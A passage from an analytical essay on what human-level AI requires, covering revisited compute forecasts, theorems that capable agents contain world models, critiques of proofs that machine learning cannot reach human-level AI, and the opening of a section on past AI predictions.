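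Karnofsky also uses the anchors to argue in the other direction. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance by 2036 above 50 percent, partly because long-horizon training would cost more than anyone could pay by then. An upper bound on the computing power required can't support this argument, because the actual requirement may be far lower, just as a repair that will cost at most $1,000 may still cost $10. His other reasons, such as the time it takes to assemble training data, don't come from a bound on computing power.

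### The forecast six years later

In February 2026 the writer Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. His figures come from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. They measure *effective compute*, which is a training run's computing power multiplied by how much more efficiently new algorithms use it.

Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson had effective compute growing about 3.6 times a year. It actually grew about 10.7 times a year. Computing power alone grew 3.6 times (the match with the forecast total is a coincidence), and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. The forecasts had algorithms improving by 30 percent a year, and they improved by 200 percent. On a logarithmic scale this accounts for about three quarters of the error:

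ln(3.0 / 1.3) / ln(10.7 / 3.6) ≈ 0.77.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on it directly, as they could on a simple benchmark. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, which have more room for improvement.

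He describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. The time needed to cover it at a constant rate of growth is

years = 12 / log10(growth per year).

If computing power grows 3.6 times a year, reaching the requirement takes about 22 years from 2020, which gives a date around 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes about 12 years, which gives a date around 2032. (Cotra's own model gives a date later than 2042 because it assumes that growth in spending slows down.) If the requirement is ten times higher than she thought, the date is only 1.8 years later at the lower rate and one year later at the higher. So someone can be badly wrong about the requirement and still predict roughly the right decade.

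But the anchors differ by much more than a factor of ten. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is almost 7 years at the higher rate and 13 at the lower. The choice of horizon therefore matters more than Alexander suggests when he says it makes little difference on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. He is more convincing when he says that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so that keeping only the middle one barely changes the forecast. That doesn't show the middle one is right, and he allows that it may have been good luck.

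In the six years since 2020, people have been able to check the rates of growth. In Yudkowsky's terms, C fell smoothly enough for them to measure how fast it was falling for tasks that AI could already do, without the change of method that he expected sooner or later. They still could not measure how large C is for human-level AI. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the corrected rates, which fits what many people now expect, but their expectations don't measure the requirement either.

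He also argues that the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take a person seconds and is still not AGI. He confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the length of the examples a system learns from, with the length of the tasks the finished system can complete. If a system trained on short examples can do long tasks, that is evidence for her short horizon.

The lower anchors have been partly tested. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP. If effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year from there, it would have passed the lifetime median of 10^28 in about 2025, but the economy is not growing ten times as fast. This is some evidence that the lifetime median is too low for present methods. At the same rate, effective compute would pass the short-horizon median around 2028 and the medium-horizon median around 2031. If transformative AI arrived at one of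 these points, its makers would learn that the compute they used was enough, but not whether less would have been enough.

### Why an upper bound is easier to justify

One working method is enough to establish an upper bound on computation, while a lower bound has to hold for unconceived alternatives too.

For example, the school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two 1,000-digit numbers take a million small multiplications. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the century's greatest mathematicians, conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. Within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that did. To multiply 23 by 41, his method calculates 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. The number of tens is 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, so the result is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. This takes three multiplications instead of four.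 Using the same trick on larger and larger blocks of digits reduces the million multiplications to roughly 60,000.

Kolmogorov could draw on thousands of years of experience with arithmetic, and his task was exactly defined. Anyone estimating the computing power needed for human-level AI has less to work from. Minimum requirements are also hard to prove. For problems such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, nobody has proved that a circuit needs more than a few logic gates for each bit of input, although every known method needs vastly more in the hardest cases.

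If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP a second is enough to do what a brain does, then running a human-level AI requires no more than that. It may require far less, just as later designs for quantum computers needed far fewer qubits than early estimates suggested. We also can't infer from his figure how much computation people will need to find or train the right software.

A lower bound is easier to defend if it covers only known methods. Companies have trained many systems with much more than AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, and none of them has transformed the economy, so that amount is very probably too little for the methods they used. Showing that it is too little for any method would require an argument that covers methods nobody has invented. That argument would also have to be consistent with Cotra's estimate that a person's brain does only about ten times that much computing by the age of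 32. The brain, however, starts with whatever evolution has already built into it.

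## Can a theorem show that every capable system must have a certain feature?

A proof can cover methods that nobody has invented yet, as the proof of a limit on noise in quantum computers did. To prove a requirement for human-level AI this way, someone has to do three things.

1. Describe a competence purely by behaviour, without mentioning how a system works inside.
2. Prove that any system with this competence has a certain feature.
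3. Show that human-level AI must have this competence.

The second step is mathematical, and researchers have recently carried it out for world models. Most of the remaining doubt is about the third step, which is not mathematical.

### Brooks, LeCun and the good regulator

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), he thought that all intelligent behaviour could come from systems that sense and act in a loop, without learning explicit representations of the world. For example, a robot that needs to know where the wall is can look. Engineers call such systems *model-free*, and some can handle a wide range of tasks. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun for the opposing view that genuine reasoning requires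 an internal world model, which a system can use to simulate outcomes and plan.

"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, seemed to have settled this question long before. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room. Richens and colleagues point out that the paper's theorem is much weaker than its title. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, always responding to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this rule as a model of the system. But the rule could be to do the same thing in every situation. For example, if a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather while its door is shut, a bolt that keeps the door shut is a perfect regulator, but the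 bolt contains no information about the weather.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem with a similar limitation. It says that anyone whose choices are consistent enough acts as if they had certain beliefs and aims. But the beliefs don't have to be true, and we may even be able to find some that fit an agent that acts at random. To prove that a competent agent needs a world model, we would have to show that its behaviour contains correct information about the world.

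### The setting of the 2025 theorem

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove that every capable agent must have a world model. Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent can choose among at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. An agent is any rule, called a policy, that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

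The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 has to succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

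### Reading the model off the agent's choices

Suppose a robot stands in front of a drawer that sometimes sticks. When it pulls the handle, the drawer opens with probability p, which we don't know. We can find out roughly what p is by giving the robot a choice of two goals:

- ring a bell, then pull the handle 25 times and have the drawer open at most k times
- sound a buzzer, then pull the handle 25 times and have the drawer open more than k times.

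The robot can't influence how often the drawer opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier goal, and we can see which one it chose from its first action. We repeat the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. When k is small the robot should sound the buzzer, and when k is large it should ring the bell. The value of k where it switches is roughly the number of times it should expect the drawer to open in 25 pulls, so dividing that value by 25 gives an estimate of p.

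The table shows what happens near the switch if p is 0.5. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely goal as long as it is at least half as likely as the other.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best possible robot | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | Buzzer | Buzzer |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Buzzer | Either |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either | Either |
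| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Bell | Either |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 | Bell | Bell |

The best possible robot switches at 12 or 13, so we would estimate p at 0.48 or 0.52. The worse robot could switch at any point from 11 to 14, so our estimate of p would fall between 0.44 and 0.56. A robot that switched at 5 would be choosing goals with almost no chance of success, so its failure rate would be too high.

Richens and colleagues prove that this works for every action in every state, with an error of at most

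√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each pull adds two steps to the goal, one for reaching the handle and pulling it and one for seeing the right result. The bell or buzzer adds one more, so 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51. With p = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10 for δ = 0, and √(0.5 / 25), or about 0.14, for δ = 0.5. The actual errors in the table are smaller because the bound has to hold for every p and every n.

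The bound on the model's error shrinks as goals get longer, so even an agent with a very high failure rate must have an accurate model if that rate holds for long enough goals. With δ = 0.99, the bound is still 0.10 when n = 5,001. But the agent doesn't have to know about rare events. If pulling the handle breaks it one time in a hundred, the best possible robot would always bet that the handle will survive 25 pulls, and a robot that thought the handle couldn't break would make the same bet.

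### Agents that look one step ahead

The paper also proves that nothing similar holds for agents whose goals all have to be met immediately after their first action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If two buttons open a door with the same probability, pressing either is a perfect choice, whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent. So we can't put any limits on the probabilities by watching what the agent does.

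This second theorem helps explain where the requirement comes from. An agent with immediate goals compares different actions with the same result, so it only needs to rank them. The robot at the drawer has to compare different numbers of successes, which it can't do reliably without some idea of how likely each success is.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, gave them either-or goals of different depths, and used their choices to estimate the environment's probabilities. For the agents with the most training, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with depth 50. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced it to 0.031. For the agents with the least training, the average error never fell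 below 0.155.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, which must hold for every goal. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since no real system does well at everything.

However, the researchers had built a world model into these agents. The method used only the agents' choices, not the model itself, so the experiment is a good test of whether one can recover a model that way. It isn't evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one, so readers have to rely on the proof for that conclusion.

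### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but doing so involves a tradeoff.

If the agent can act at random, the result holds only for δ below 0.5. A robot that flips a coin to choose between bell and buzzer succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best possible robot. It has a failure rate of 0.5, but we can't learn anything about the drawer from its choices. So the error of 0.14 we calculated for δ = 0.5 applies only to agents that never randomize. Allowing randomness also loosens the bound for smaller failure rates. With 25 pulls, p = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

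Surprisingly, the theorem still holds when states are hidden, even in a world where every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually end up in front of the drawer and pull the handle often enough, and it could do so without ever noticing that it had achieved its goal. Only the first decision takes any knowledge. He adds that the result might fail if speed mattered, and that it does fail in such a world if goals refer to what the agent can observe instead of to the true state. This second point weakens the extension to hidden states a good deal, because a person who gives a machine a goal usually wants it to be able to tell when it has finished.

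Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Writing out the choice between at most 12 and more than 12 successes in 25 pulls requires listing all 33 million possible sequences of results. He needs only two sequences at a time, such as two successes in a row or one failure. If the best possible agent prefers the two successes, then their probability, p², is at least the probability of one failure, 1 − p, so p is at least about 0.62. The theorem therefore applies to more agents, because more agents are good at simple goals than at complicated ones.

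### What an agent has to remember

In these theorems, the agent has to act well from the start in a world whose probabilities are fixed. But people usually have to find out what kind of world they are in. For example, someone who rents a car may discover at the first junction that the wiper and indicator levers are the other way round.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in that position. It proves that if two possible worlds require different actions in the same observed state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each. If the agent saw and remembered the same things in both worlds, it would act the same way in both, and that would be wrong in one of them.

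They illustrate this with a small game in which an agent walks down a corridor to a fork and must go up or down. In half of the games the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told. An agent with no memory reached the right end 19 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because it often failed to leave the fork before time ran out. An agent that could see its last three steps succeeded 88 percent of the time. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, managed 75 to 78 percent. Their lower scores probably reflect the difficulty of training such networks, since one that was told whether the controls were swapped also got only 78 percent.

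The researchers then tried to tell from the agents' internal states whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, nobody could have known, and the researchers' guesses were no better than chance. Once the agent had tried one direction and come back, the guesses were right at least 97 percent of the time for the agents with memory, but still no better than chance for the agent without memory.

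This first theorem shows only that the agent must tell the two worlds apart. To show that the agent's memory contains a model of how the world responds to actions, Yamin and colleagues must assume that the memory is enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of test goals. Since success on these goals depends only on what happens at the next step, they are close to assuming the conclusion.

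An agent could also store the information in its environment. If it could mark the wall at the fork, it would not need to remember anything, because the two worlds would then look different to it.

### Which assumptions are left

The environment still has to be finite, its probabilities must not change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The last assumption is the least realistic, because the proof depends on trying the same thing repeatedly, and some actions, such as breaking an egg or launching a rocket, can't be undone. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to skills that people use only when they get a single attempt. The world also rarely returns to exactly the same state, so in practice an agent would have to treat similar situations as the same, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

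If the probabilities can change, an agent may need to know more. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned what causes what. In a fixed environment, an agent can do without some of that knowledge. For example, a thermometer's reading and the temperature of the room rise and fall together, so an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, unless someone heats the thermometer directly.

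### Information without a module

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the world. As Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent has a separate part that stores this information, or that it uses the information to plan. The adding machine described earlier looked up every sum in an enormous table. A similar table, listing the right first action for every goal and every history, would meet the theorem's conditions. We could work out the environment's probabilities from that table, even though an agent using it would only be looking up actions.

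Richens and colleagues think the theorem removes a key reason for taking the model-free route, since there is no way to avoid learning a model, and gives engineers a reason to build one in. But the theorem also implies that a model-free system that becomes good at enough goals will have acquired the same information anyway, so it doesn't settle what a laboratory should build. It also doesn't show which route takes less data or computing power.

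The theorem does rule out one reading of Brooks, that a robot can always look at the world instead of holding information about it. A robot can look at the drawer to see whether it is open, but it can't see how often the drawer would open in the next 25 pulls. To choose well before it starts pulling, it must already have that information in some form. If Brooks meant only that the information doesn't have to be explicitly represented, the theorem doesn't contradict him.

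LeCun's side can't get much more from the theorem. Someone who says that language models will never be generally capable because they have no world model still has to show that the information is missing. The theorem can't help with that, because it proves that any system competent in the required way has the information, and so has a world model, whether or not its makers intended it to.

### Mathematics and other closed worlds

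Nwadike and colleagues object to making world models part of the definition of reasoning. Mathematics, formal logic and puzzles have explicit rules, and nobody has to learn from the physical world to work within them. They argue that requiring a world model confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the theorem. We can treat a chessboard or a half-finished proof as a state and a legal move as an action. Each move then has only one possible result, so p is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. An agent that is good at reaching many different positions must therefore have exact information about what the moves do. But this is only knowledge of the rules, which is very different from the model of the physical world that people usually have in mind.

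The objection is more damaging to the idea that a world model is the main thing AI needs. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. Someone who has learned them perfectly still plays badly, because the hard part is searching through the consequences. Richens and colleagues say only that an agent with an accurate model could "in principle" do well at any task. For many tasks that people find difficult, the whole problem is working out what to do once you have the model.

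### Does human-level AI have to meet the condition?

Richens and colleagues take the theorem to show that there is no model-free shortcut to human-level AI. This follows only if human-level AI has to meet their condition, which people often don't meet.

The condition compares an agent with the best possible agent, which acts as if it knew the true probabilities. Nobody comes close to that in politics or the stock market, and Richens and colleagues accept that where the dynamics are too hard to learn, no agent can be sure of meeting the condition. The agent also has to choose well from its first action. A new employee can't do that, but most people would say she shows general intelligence by learning the job in a few months. A machine that began with no model of a workplace and learned as fast as she did could be human-level without meeting the condition on its first day.

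It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a machine able to do the full range of people's work very likely needs a good deal of information about the results of actions, at least by the time it has learned the job. Much of this work consists of reaching goals several steps away when the result of each step is uncertain, such as running an experiment or getting a family to an airport. In the parts of the world they have learned to handle, people do this much better than someone who had no idea what their actions would lead to, and the machine must do so too. Few people on either side of the dispute would deny this claim, which is compatible with many different designs.

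Using the same strategy for another feature involves the same trade-off. The more demanding the competence in the first step, the easier it is to prove that a system needs the feature, but the harder it is to show that every human-level AI must have that competence. The coffee test is an extreme case. It is trivial to prove that a machine needs an arm to pass it, so all the disagreement is about whether human-level AI has to pass it.

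## Can it be proved that a proposed route to human-level AI must fail?

A proof that some route, such as learning from data, can't lead to human-level AI would also prove that human-level AI requires a different route, although it may not show which one.

Some proofs of this kind are correct. The simplest neural network has a single unit, which multiplies each input by a number, adds the results to a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Suppose we want it to answer yes only when exactly one of two lamps is on, where each input is 1 if its lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Let a and b be the numbers that multiply the two inputs, and c the constant. With one lamp on, the total must be above zero, so a + c > 0 and b + c > 0. With both off or both on, the total must be zero or less, so c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the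 other two gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no amount of data or computing power will train this network to do the task.

Minsky and Seymour Papert proved many results like this in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The requirement for more than one layer applies only to builders who use such units. The proof works because the network and the task are defined exactly, and people can obviously do the task.

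### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a far broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that machine learning cannot produce human-like or human-level AI in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

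Each situation s is a string of n binary digits. Out of all possible behaviours B, some set B_s counts as human-like in that situation. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, for which

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction is how often random guessing would succeed. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time, and a program that succeeds 5.1 percent of the time could be good enough when n is 1,000. She only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program each time she tries.

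Van Rooij and her co-authors call this problem AI-by-Learning. They argue that it is *intractable*, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of n-digit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program no longer than k gets every label right, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. This is hard because a short program can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program, as a good cipher does.

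In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is NP-hard. A tractable method for solving it would lead to tractable methods for thousands of other problems, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, although nobody has proved it. The rest of the argument assumes they are right.

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a tractable method for AI-by-Learning.
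2. Give her method the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, the first option is true. If it doesn't, the second is almost certainly true, because otherwise her method would have found a better program.
5. So her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no tractable solution. Therefore she has no such method.

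Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that systems that seem human-like are "decoys". They extend the conclusion to abilities such as language and perception. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole.

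### The patterns that the proof covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof is about a different problem from Dr Ingenia's. She wants a method that can learn human behaviour, but in the second step her method has to learn the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail to learn those. The proof therefore shows only that no tractable method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program can produce, which computer scientists already knew.

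Human behaviour has structure that an arbitrary pattern lacks. A person playing chess, for example, nearly always makes a legal move. Such structure can make a hard problem easy. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard in general, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest route visits them in order around it.

The same proof would show that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, because nothing in the mathematics depends on the data being about people. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained one that did this well in 2012. Van Rooij and her co-authors could answer that ImageNet is a limited task, while their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. That answer doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example. A program can easily learn to tell whether an image's average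 brightness is above or below the midpoint, for images of any size, but the proof would imply that learning this is intractable too.

Nobody has shown that building a human-like AI is even harder in practice than in van Rooij and colleagues' model. They say it must be, because real engineers have worse data and aim higher. Perfect data and a low standard do make Dr Ingenia's task in the model easier, but having to learn arbitrary patterns makes it harder.

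Guerzhoy reads the original paper and a remark by van Rooij on social media as suggesting the answer that the proof allows only patterns a computer can sample efficiently. He replies that these still include strings of gibberish that no person would produce.

A better defence starts from another remark in the paper, that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything that is computable. If so, human behaviour may include patterns that are extremely hard to learn. One candidate is SHA-256, a procedure that turns any message into 256 scrambled binary digits. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one of its 64 rounds by hand in under 17 minutes. At that pace, a person could process a short message in about 18 hours. As far as anyone knows, no method could learn the procedure in a realistic time from messages and their outputs alone.

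However, people don't learn SHA-256 from questions and answers alone either, because they read the instructions. Guerzhoy points out that learning a procedure may become easy if the training data include its code or intermediate steps. So the example supports only a modest requirement for this one route, which is that data meant to teach a machine SHA-256 should include more than questions and answers.

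The disagreement has continued. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the Ingenia theorem to illustrate how stating an argument formally can help people find its flaws. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that Radboud University publicized, van Rooij and Guest still cite the 2024 paper for the claim that AI systems are decoys.

Guerzhoy's mathematical objection seems decisive. It doesn't show that learning from data will succeed, and he doesn't claim that it does. Van Rooij and her co-authors are right that nobody who calls human-level AI inevitable has a method that provably leads to it, but a forecast can have good support without a proof.

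### No free lunch

The *no free lunch* theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, can look like an even more general obstacle. They show that, averaged over every possible pattern, all learning methods do equally well on examples they haven't seen. Suppose every swan is either white or black, and a learner has seen nine swans, all white. Only two ways of colouring ten swans fit what it has seen, one in which the tenth is white and one in which it is black. Averaged over both, guessing white is no better than guessing black.

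You have to assume that all patterns are equally likely to conclude from this that no machine can learn a wide range of tasks. If that were true, people couldn't learn either, so there would be no human ability for an AI to match.

A learner can do much better if it has a suitable *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. For example, a lamp might be wired to 100 switches and light exactly when an odd number of the switches in a secret set are up. There are 2^100 possible sets, too many to try one by one. But a program that assumes the lamp follows a rule of this kind can treat each example as an equation and find the set from a little more than 100 random examples in about a million steps.

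The theorems therefore support the requirement that any system that learns must have some inductive bias. This requirement applies to every possible design, but it helps a builder almost as little as the requirement of 34 bits of memory, because every learning program already has some bias. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a bias that suits human-level AI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

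### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed his argument. It depends on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any set of axioms and mechanical rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly if the rules can't prove it. If the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, they can't prove G, so G is true.

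1. A machine that does mathematics follows a fixed set of rules.
2. If those rules are consistent, the machine can't prove its own statement G.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. So whichever machine we choose, a person can do something that it can't.

*Learning in brain and machine* takes the argument to suggest that the mind is not a formal logical system, and criticizes decades of AI research that tried to model it as one.

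The third step assumes, without saying so, that a person knows the rules are consistent. Without that knowledge, Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. Nobody could be sure that the rules are consistent for a program complicated enough to do everything a mathematician does.

Lucas's argument also works only if the machine never contradicts itself, but people sometimes do, and a human-level AI could as well. Alan Turing had already said in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it doesn't claim to be infallible. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an example much like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that this sentence is true and say so, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas.

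### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no route that uses computers can lead to human-level AI. They restate the argument of their 2022 book and defend it against critics.

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system keeps evolving, is never in equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states.
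2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past behaviour don't reliably show how they will behave in future.
3. People can therefore model them mathematically only in part, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
5. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A process is *ergodic* if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over all possible cases at one time. The physicist Ole Peters uses a gamble to illustrate a process that is not ergodic. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much money after every two rounds. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000,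 while a typical player has 52 cents.

Their evidence for the first premise includes cases where drugs or brain diseases damage thinking by disturbing only part of the system. These cases show only what one design depends on, just as taking the carry lever out of the brass adding machine does.

The second premise conflates being non-ergodic with having a future that may differ from the past. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, and then tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, because each run gives all heads or all tails while the average over both coins is half heads. But after one toss we can predict every later one. Tossing a fair coin is ergodic, yet nobody can predict the next toss. Learning from the past is risky because the future may differ from it, and a process can be non-ergodic without that problem. Landgrebe and Smith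 say that simple examples like the gamble don't generalize to real complex systems. That may be so, but then the argument has to rest on something other than non-ergodicity.

Minds and societies keep changing, so the training data for an AI will never cover everything it meets. Landgrebe and Smith are right that good results on past data therefore don't guarantee good results later. But their conclusion requires that failure be guaranteed, which is a much stronger claim. They also predict that machines will not cope with sequences of words that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since nearly every new letter of 200 words is such a sequence and language models can summarize it. They may mean situations that are new in some deeper way, but we would need experiments to find out whether machines can cope with those.

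The third premise is plausible, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models can work well. Language models, for instance, produce mostly correct syntax. In an earlier article, *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they describe such systems as merely computing the most likely sequence of symbols. But people have only partial models of the world too, and Landgrebe and Smith don't say how complete a machine's model has to be. A system also doesn't need a model of everything it deals with. An autopilot can keep an aeroplane level in unpredictable turbulence by measuring each tilt and correcting it.

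The fourth premise is true if "mathematical model" includes anything a computer can calculate. But in that sense, the program doesn't have to be a model of a human being. The conclusion that no computer can reproduce human intelligence follows only if a machine must copy the human system to do the same cognitive work.

### The argument from computable physics

Their critics often reply with an argument from physics.

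1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to the laws of physics.
3. A powerful enough quantum computer could simulate any such system as precisely as we like. (This is a version of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985.)
4. So nothing in principle prevents a computer from doing what a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, answer that the principle is a conjecture and that physics provides only incomplete models of nature. They add that a simulation would need the right equations, the starting state of about 10^26 particles, and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and that nobody can obtain all this. This second answer is a good one, because even if the argument from physics is sound, it shows only that a suitable program could exist, not how to find it.

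But the answer also weakens their own position. They say they don't regard a complex system's dynamics as uncomputable once known, so their claim must be that the program can't be found. To prove that, they would have to rule out every way of finding it, including training, trial and error, and methods nobody has thought of.

Landgrebe and Smith's last answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. But a person can't either, and they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such an environment without preparation. An exact simulation with the same senses and means of acting would respond as well as the original, and human-level AI doesn't have to do better.

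### What would close the gap

The arguments of Van Rooij, Lucas, and Landgrebe and Smith all depend on connecting a formal problem to what people actually do. That connection is trivial for the single unit and the two lamps. To prove that a much broader route fails, someone would first need to identify a precise property of human cognitive work and show that the work has it. For example, the property that a computer can sample something efficiently is precise, but the brightness of images has it too. Coming from a complex system fits people better, but it is too vague to use in a calculation.

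They would then have to prove that every method on the route fails at any work with this property, including methods with helpful inductive biases. The failure would also have to occur at the sizes and error rates that matter in practice. The Ingenia theorem is about how difficulty grows as n increases without limit, which by itself doesn't establish how hard the problem is at any particular size.

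Two checks can expose a bad proof early. One is to replace human-level AI with something engineers have already built, as Guerzhoy did with image classification. The other is to replace the machine with a person. If the argument still applies in either case, it must contain a mistake or be about the wrong problem.

Researchers can prove more about narrower routes. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do only a limited kind of computation before it produces its first word of output. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that has to answer at once can't keep track of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, although a patient person can. But Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that transformers can solve problems of this kind if they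 write down intermediate steps. The proof therefore establishes a requirement that a builder can meet by letting the system write out its working.

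## How have past claims about what AI needs turned out?

Proofs about what AI needs are rare, so most people who have made claims about this have relied on their own judgement. They have done so for about seventy years, long enough to check how good that judgement was.

If someone said in 1960 that human-level AI needs symbols, nobody can judge whether the claim is right without a system that everyone accepts as human-level. We can only test narrower claims that go with it. If the same person said that no program would ever play good chess without symbols, one program that plays well without them proves the person wrong about chess. They can still hold the broader claim, though it has lost some support.

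### Turning an opinion into a prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed a method for finding these narrower claims. They count any statement about future AI that events could prove false as a prediction, and they sort predictions into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000"
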